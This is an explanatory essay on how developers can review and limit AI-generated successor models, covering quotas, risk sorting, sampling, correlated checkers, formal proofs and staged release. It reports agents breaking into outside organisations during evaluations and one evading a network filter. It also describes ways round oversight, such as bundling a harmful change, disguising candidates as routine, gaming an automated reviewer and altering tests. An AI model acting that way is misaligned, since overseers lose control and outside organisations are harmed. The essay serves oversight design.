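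In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The research organisation METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company then imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning of its latest models for deployment and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

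After disclosing that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI announced another pause in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that an agent in a training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

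A pause works like a generation quota of zero for one class of work. A submission quota would not have prevented these incidents, because the agents caused them during training and testing, before anyone could have submitted the agents as candidates. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop some production for weeks when it considers the reason serious enough. But they ended, or were due to end, when the company judged its safeguards adequate, and that condition did not depend on whether reviewers had caught up. A quota would have to keep working even when nothing has gone wrong.

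### Bundling and other ways round a quota

A generator limited to 16 candidates a week could pack ten changes into each one. Reviewers would then face 160 changes, and a strong overall score could hide a harmful change. If nine changes each add a point and the tenth weakens a safeguard and lowers the score by three, the candidate's score still rises by six.

Counting review time against the limit removes most of the advantage of bundling changes. Ten changes that take 6 hours each need 60 hours. Checking each of the 45 pairs for conflicts at 10 minutes a pair adds 7.5 hours, so the bundle uses 67.5 of the team's 96 hours and leaves time for only four single changes. Reviewers should also be able to return a bundle for splitting. Splitting doesn't work for a retrained model, because one training run can mix thousands of changes to the data that nobody can separate afterwards. The developer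 then has to base the hours counted on how much testing the model's behaviour needs, which is harder to estimate.

Exemptions for trusted contributors are another way around a cap. Chiang reports that since 28 October, GitHub has let projects automatically exempt people whose accounts are old enough or who have had enough pull requests merged. He argues that caps address volume but not trust, since the malicious releases in two well-known attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, came from accounts that projects already trusted. A lineage with a long record of sound successors might reasonably be allowed to submit more candidates, but that record should never exempt them from review.

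### Losing good candidates

A quota of 16 discards 99.2 per cent of the candidates, including some good ones. The loss depends on how closely the filter's ranking matches true quality. The table assumes that quality follows a bell curve and that reviewers can identify the best of the 16 candidates they examine.

| How the developer chooses from 2,000 candidates | Average quality of the choice, in standard deviations above the mean |
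|---|---|
| Reviews 16 at random | 1.8 |
| Reviews the top 16 from a weak filter (correlation with quality 0.3) | 2.5 |
| Reviews the top 16 from a fairly good filter (correlation 0.7) | 3.2 |
| Reviews all 2,000 | 3.4 |

With the fairly good filter, reviewing 16 candidates achieves nearly as much as reviewing all 2,000 and takes less than a hundredth of the work. A better filter would recover more of the loss than a larger quota. The calculation assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. It also leaves out flaws that raise scores, which can make even a highly correlated filter dangerous.

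A developer can also avoid the replacement effect from the conference simulation because, unlike a conference, it has no programme to fill. If none of the 16 candidates is good enough in a given week, it can keep the parent.

### Pressure to raise the number

When a release is late, managers can raise the quota without hiring anyone by changing the formula's inputs. Increasing the target utilisation to 95 per cent gives 19 candidates a week but leaves reviewers almost no slack. Cutting the expected review time from 6 hours to 3 gives 32 candidates a week, with half as much time to review each one.

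A determined manager can still get around a formula, but the change will be visible. To submit 32 candidates, the manager has to write down that a review takes 3 hours, and anyone can check that figure against the hours reviewers recorded. The person who sets the review time should not also be responsible for the generator's output. If an emergency justifies an exception, the sign-offs should record how long each review took, so that nobody mistakes a 3-hour review for a 6-hour one.

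### Competitors without a quota

A submission quota puts a company at less of a disadvantage than it may fear against a rival that adopts new variants as fast as its systems can make them, because the company's search can continue at full speed. Review also improves the choice as well as making it safer. Under the assumptions of the last table, a company whose people examine the top 16 candidates gets an average quality of 3.2, compared with 2.4 for a rival that adopts the fairly good filter's first choice without review.

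The rival still gets its successor days or weeks earlier, and it can adopt many more. If it promotes another 16 unreviewed variants a week and 2 per cent have a serious flaw, it will put about 17 more flawed successors into use each year. If most of the harm falls on other people, the rival has little reason to slow down, and a single company can't change that incentive by adopting a quota on its own.

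A common rule could require each company to publish its reviewer hours, its hours per review and the number of variants it promoted, none of which reveals how its models work. It would not need to set the same quota for every company, since companies have different numbers of reviewers and different kinds of candidates. If a company wrote a quota into its own safety framework, the auditors required by the Illinois law would have something specific to check.

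## Ways to check more with the same reviewers

A team with 96 hours of review time a week can examine 16 candidates thoroughly if each takes 6 hours. To examine more without hiring anyone, it has to spend less time on some candidates or have a machine do part of the checking. Software companies have tried both with code, and in autumn 2026 mathematicians had to cope with hundreds of AI-written proofs, some of which a computer had already checked.

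### Sorting candidates by risk

Meta sorts code changes by risk on a very large scale. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that changes per developer rose by 51 per cent in a year, mostly because of AI agents. The share that people reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Meta responded with RADAR, a system that decides which changes can skip human review.

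RADAR first applies fixed rules, such as one that excludes open-source code. A machine-learning model then estimates how likely a code change is to cause an incident in Meta's live services and ranks it against other changes. Finally, an LLM reads the change. It can approve only if it rates its own confidence at least 8 out of 10 and finds nothing but safe kinds of edit, such as deleting unused code.

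| Source of the change | What the change must pass | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rewriting rule that uses no LLM | Engineers approve the rule once | None for each change |
| An AI agent following approved instructions | The fixed rules, a risk score among the safest 50 or 20 per cent, and the LLM's review | None, but a person can reject the change during a delay before it merges |
| A person | The fixed rules, a risk score normally among the safest 5 per cent, and the LLM's review | After merging, or none if the change passes stricter tests |
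| Any source, if the change fails a step | – | Full review before merging |

The limit is looser for AI agents, but each set of instructions covers one kind of job and must have gone 60 days without causing an incident. Meta also limits how many changes each set can merge per day, with caps ranging from 10 to 2,000. It excludes instructions with "test" in their names so that agents can't alter the tests without a person reviewing the change.

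RADAR has reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000. These changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and engineers later undid them at a third of the rate. Adams and colleagues say that this is not a causal estimate, and the risk score shows why. In one example setting, the score flags 10 per cent of changes, including 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. A flagged change is then 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, so the unflagged changes would look much safer even if review made no difference. To measure what human review adds, Meta would have to compare similar low-risk changes with and without it.

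In the same setting, a sorter that makes mistakes can still help. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidates have a serious flaw and the team has time for 100 thorough reviews, each of which catches 80 per cent of flaws. If the team reviews the 100 candidates that the sorter flags, it sees 12 of the flawed ones and catches about 10. If it picks 100 at random, it catches one or two. If it spreads the same hours over all 1,000 and each quick review catches 10 per cent of flaws, it catches two.

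Sorting is the best use of reviewers' time here, but about 10 flawed candidates still get through, including eight that nobody looked at. Mistakenly flagging a sound candidate only wastes a reviewer's time.

Such a sorter would be harder to build for AI models. Meta's sorter predicts incidents in ordinary software, while few laboratories have a long record of model variants that caused harm. If candidates that look routine get through more often, the generator may also learn to make its candidates look routine. It would be safer to check first for the fixed warning signs that trigger a fresh review, such as a change to a safeguard, and use a risk score only to rank the remaining candidates.

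### Checking a random sample

Random sampling lets a team estimate how many flaws remain among candidates that nobody would otherwise read. If a share p of them is defective, the chance that n random checks all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest defect rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

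p ≈ 3/n.

If n checks find no defects, we can be 95 per cent confident that the defect rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 checks, the limit is about 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, 300 clean checks in a row would happen less than one time in 20. If the checks find one defect, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 per cent for 300 checks.

At 6 hours each, 300 checks would fill the team's review time for nearly 19 weeks. The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every flaw in what they check. If they catch 80 per cent of flaws, 300 clean checks put the limit at about 1.25 per cent. If they only glance and catch 10 per cent, the limit is about 10 per cent. A team therefore gains little by checking more items less thoroughly.

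A clean sample is also weak evidence against rare, severe flaws. If one candidate in 10,000 is dangerous, a sample of 300 has only a 3 per cent chance of including a dangerous one. Ruling out that rate would take about 30,000 clean checks. Even a limit of 1 per cent could allow a few flawed variants a week if a laboratory puts hundreds into use.

The result covers only the set of candidates the team sampled from. If a developer changes the generator, its training data or the model it starts from, the next batch may have different flaws, and the earlier checks set no limit on how common those are. A team that reviews 16 random candidates a week and changes its generator every Monday would never get the limit below about 17 per cent. Candidates from one lineage can also inherit the same flaw, so 300 closely related variants may provide little more evidence than a few unrelated ones.

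Sampling is most useful alongside a risk sorter. If reviewers find several serious flaws in a small random sample from the lowest-risk tier, the sorter is putting dangerous candidates there. Someone other than the generator must choose the sample, and only after the generator has finished. Otherwise, the generator could take more care with the candidates that people will see.

### What automated reviewers catch

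An automated reviewer can read every candidate, and companies have adopted such tools quickly. In the most relevant test, Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that automated Claude review of every code change would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users (*When AI builds itself*).

Catching a third of these bugs is a substantial gain, because all of them had got past Anthropic's existing checks. But the other two-thirds would still have got through, so the result doesn't justify removing the human reviewer. The test also covers only bugs that caused incidents on one service. Anthropic presents them as mistakes by its engineers, so the test may not show how well Claude finds faults in code that Claude wrote.

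Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the review tool the company sells finds issues in 84 per cent of Anthropic's own large code changes and 31 per cent of its small ones, and that engineers mark less than 1 per cent of the findings as incorrect. These figures show that most findings are worth reading, but not how many bugs the tool misses. A tool that found 10 real bugs and missed 90 would have no incorrect findings.

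Developers' experience is more mixed. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the question, 54 per cent said that AI comments failed to catch every important issue at least half the time.

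Most respondents said AI had made their reviews better (78 per cent) and faster (68 per cent). But 56 per cent said keeping up with the volume had become harder since AI-assisted coding began, while 22 per cent said it had become easier. Newman and colleagues tested four measures of how much people used or encountered AI review, and none was associated with less difficulty in keeping up. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who didn't.

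This doesn't show that AI review makes the problem worse, because the interviews suggest that people with heavy workloads are more likely to turn to AI, and the survey can't show how they would have coped without it. The finding is still evidence against the idea that a company can solve its review problem just by adopting these tools, since 82 per cent of the respondents had already used AI for review. Some of the time saved goes into checking the AI's comments. Among people who had seen such comments on changes they were reviewing, 89 per cent checked whether the comments were valid.

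The survey also suggests that the tool is better used before submission. The strategies that developers rated most helpful included a step in which the author or an AI tool looks for faults and the author fixes them before another person reviews the work. A generator could likewise repair the faults an automated reviewer finds and submit only the repaired version. Newman and colleagues measured how helpful developers found the step, not whether it reduced faults.

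An automated reviewer used during repair can become part of the evaluator. After many rounds, the generator may produce candidates that pass this reviewer but still contain faults it can't detect. A developer can reduce this risk by running a second automated reviewer only on finished candidates, much as researchers save a test set for the final measurement.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

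Suppose that a generator checks its own work and misses 10 per cent of flaws, and that an automated reviewer also misses 10 per cent. If their misses are independent, 1 per cent of flaws get past both. If they miss exactly the same flaws, 10 per cent get past both and the reviewer has added nothing. For cases in between, with a miss rate m for each and a correlation ρ between their misses,

share that gets past both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

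With m at 10 per cent and ρ at 0.5, the share is 5.5 per cent, so a moderate correlation removes half the benefit an independent reviewer would bring.

When the same model generates and reviews the work, its errors in the two roles are likely to be highly correlated, because both rely on the same learned assumptions. Using another company's model as the reviewer helps less than we might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models with the same developer or design had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025), which introduced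 the CAPA measure, found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

These studies used test questions, so we can't use their figures in the formula to predict how many of a successor's flaws will escape review. The evidence from code review is more limited. Newman and colleagues interviewed developers, some of whom had several AI agents review the same change, and the agents sometimes reported the same issues. Survey respondents still rated extra passes as one of the more useful ways to improve AI review, so the overlap is evidently only partial.

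A laboratory can measure the correlation for its own systems. It could plant 100 known flaws in sound candidates and record which ones each checker misses. If each misses 10 and six of those are the same, 6 per cent get past both, and the laboratory should plan for that figure instead of the 1 per cent expected if the checkers' misses were independent. The planted flaws need to resemble the generator's actual mistakes, because a checker that spots flaws invented by people may still miss the generator's own.

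A reviewer with different evidence may help more than another reader of the same text. A program that runs the candidate and records which files it opens can reveal a fault that every model missed when reading the code. People who know why someone asked for the change also have different evidence.

### Candidates that carry a proof

A generator can sometimes supply evidence that a simple program can check, so nobody has to trust the generator or another AI model. Mathematical proofs in Lean, which a computer can check step by step, are the clearest case.

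On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems and most of the results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

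The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. A tired reader can easily miss a sign error, but Lean would reject a step that relied on one. The case also shows that one unchecked result can spoil others that build on it, as a flawed successor can spoil its descendants.

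Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Infobae also quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

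OpenAI had taken more responsibility for a smaller release in August. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its staff said they had helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. The company described the October manuscripts as raw research data. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought it should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). That would have been a simple way to sort by risk, using the strength of the evidence instead of a predicted score.

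When proofs aren't formal, experts have to check them. In February, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of such attempts is hard to establish without expert review. Experts' feedback suggested at least five attempts were likely correct, but one that OpenAI had been confident about was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

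A Lean proof establishes that a formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms used, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that every variant in a certain class is safe, but mistakenly defines the class so that no variant can belong to it. The statement is then true because the class is empty, and Lean will accept a proof of it. A person has to read the definition to notice that the proof doesn't apply to any real variant.

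A formal proof can also differ from the argument that people read. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team under Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge studied OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result and found that the Lean code does not correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result may well be correct, but anyone who accepted the paper because of the Lean certificate was relying on a check that did not cover the paper's proof.

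A Lean proof also doesn't show whether a result is new or worth knowing. Scientific American reports that one result from OpenAI's Astra model was less original than it first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. According to Infobae, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field, number theory; he thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Another mathematician found even the roughly 40-page list of summaries overwhelming.

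For most safety properties, developers can neither state exactly what they want nor prove that an AI successor has it, so they can't use proofs, which would otherwise be ideal. "No three points on a line" has an exact definition, but nobody has a formula that separates deceptive answers from honest ones, or dangerous chemistry advice from a school lesson. Even with a formula, a proof would have to cover every possible input. If a model reads text as fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-fragment prompts. Testing them all is impossible, and a proof would have to work from billions of weights whose purpose people mostly can't determine. Whether an answer does harm also depends on who receives it and what they do next, neither of which is part of the model.

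Researchers can prove narrower properties, such as that a small image classifier will give the same label however someone alters a few pixels within a set limit. Developers can also prove things about the ordinary code around a model, such as that an agent's program never sends a payment without first running a permission check, or that a faster version of a routine always gives the same result as the original. If a generator supplied such proofs, reviewers could skip those parts and spend their time on the model's behaviour. They would still need to read exactly what was proved, because a proof that the permission check always runs doesn't rule out a check that approves every payment.

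### Releasing in stages and going back

Even with all these checks, some flawed candidates will be promoted. In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users, watches for problems and expands the release only if none appear. If something goes wrong, the developer rolls back to the previous version. Adams and colleagues explain that Meta releases its code changes this way in addition to reviewing them.

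Staged release limits the harm from common faults but, like random sampling, is poor at finding rare ones. Suppose a service answers a million requests a day and a new model harms someone in one request out of 1,000. If the developer sends the new model 1 per cent of the traffic and notices the problem after a day, about 10 people are harmed instead of about 1,000. But if the fault appears in one request out of a million, the first day has only a 1 per cent chance of revealing it.

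It also works only for harm that someone notices quickly. A crash shows up in the logs within minutes, while a model that gives slightly worse medical advice may leave no obvious trace. Developers need to decide in advance what they will measure and what result will trigger a rollback, because a team proud of its release may otherwise explain away early warnings.

Rollback restores the old version, but it doesn't undo what the new one did. It can't make a published password secret again or make someone forget how to build a weapon. It also doesn't protect against harm before release, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

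When a developer rolls back a successor that helped to build other systems, it must also withdraw or retest every descendant. It can identify these from records of which model wrote each system's training data. To keep this manageable, the developer can let a new successor produce only a few variants at first and keep them out of use until the successor's trial ends. But where a single failure could do permanent harm, the developer has to find the flaw before giving the successor the access it would need to cause that harm.
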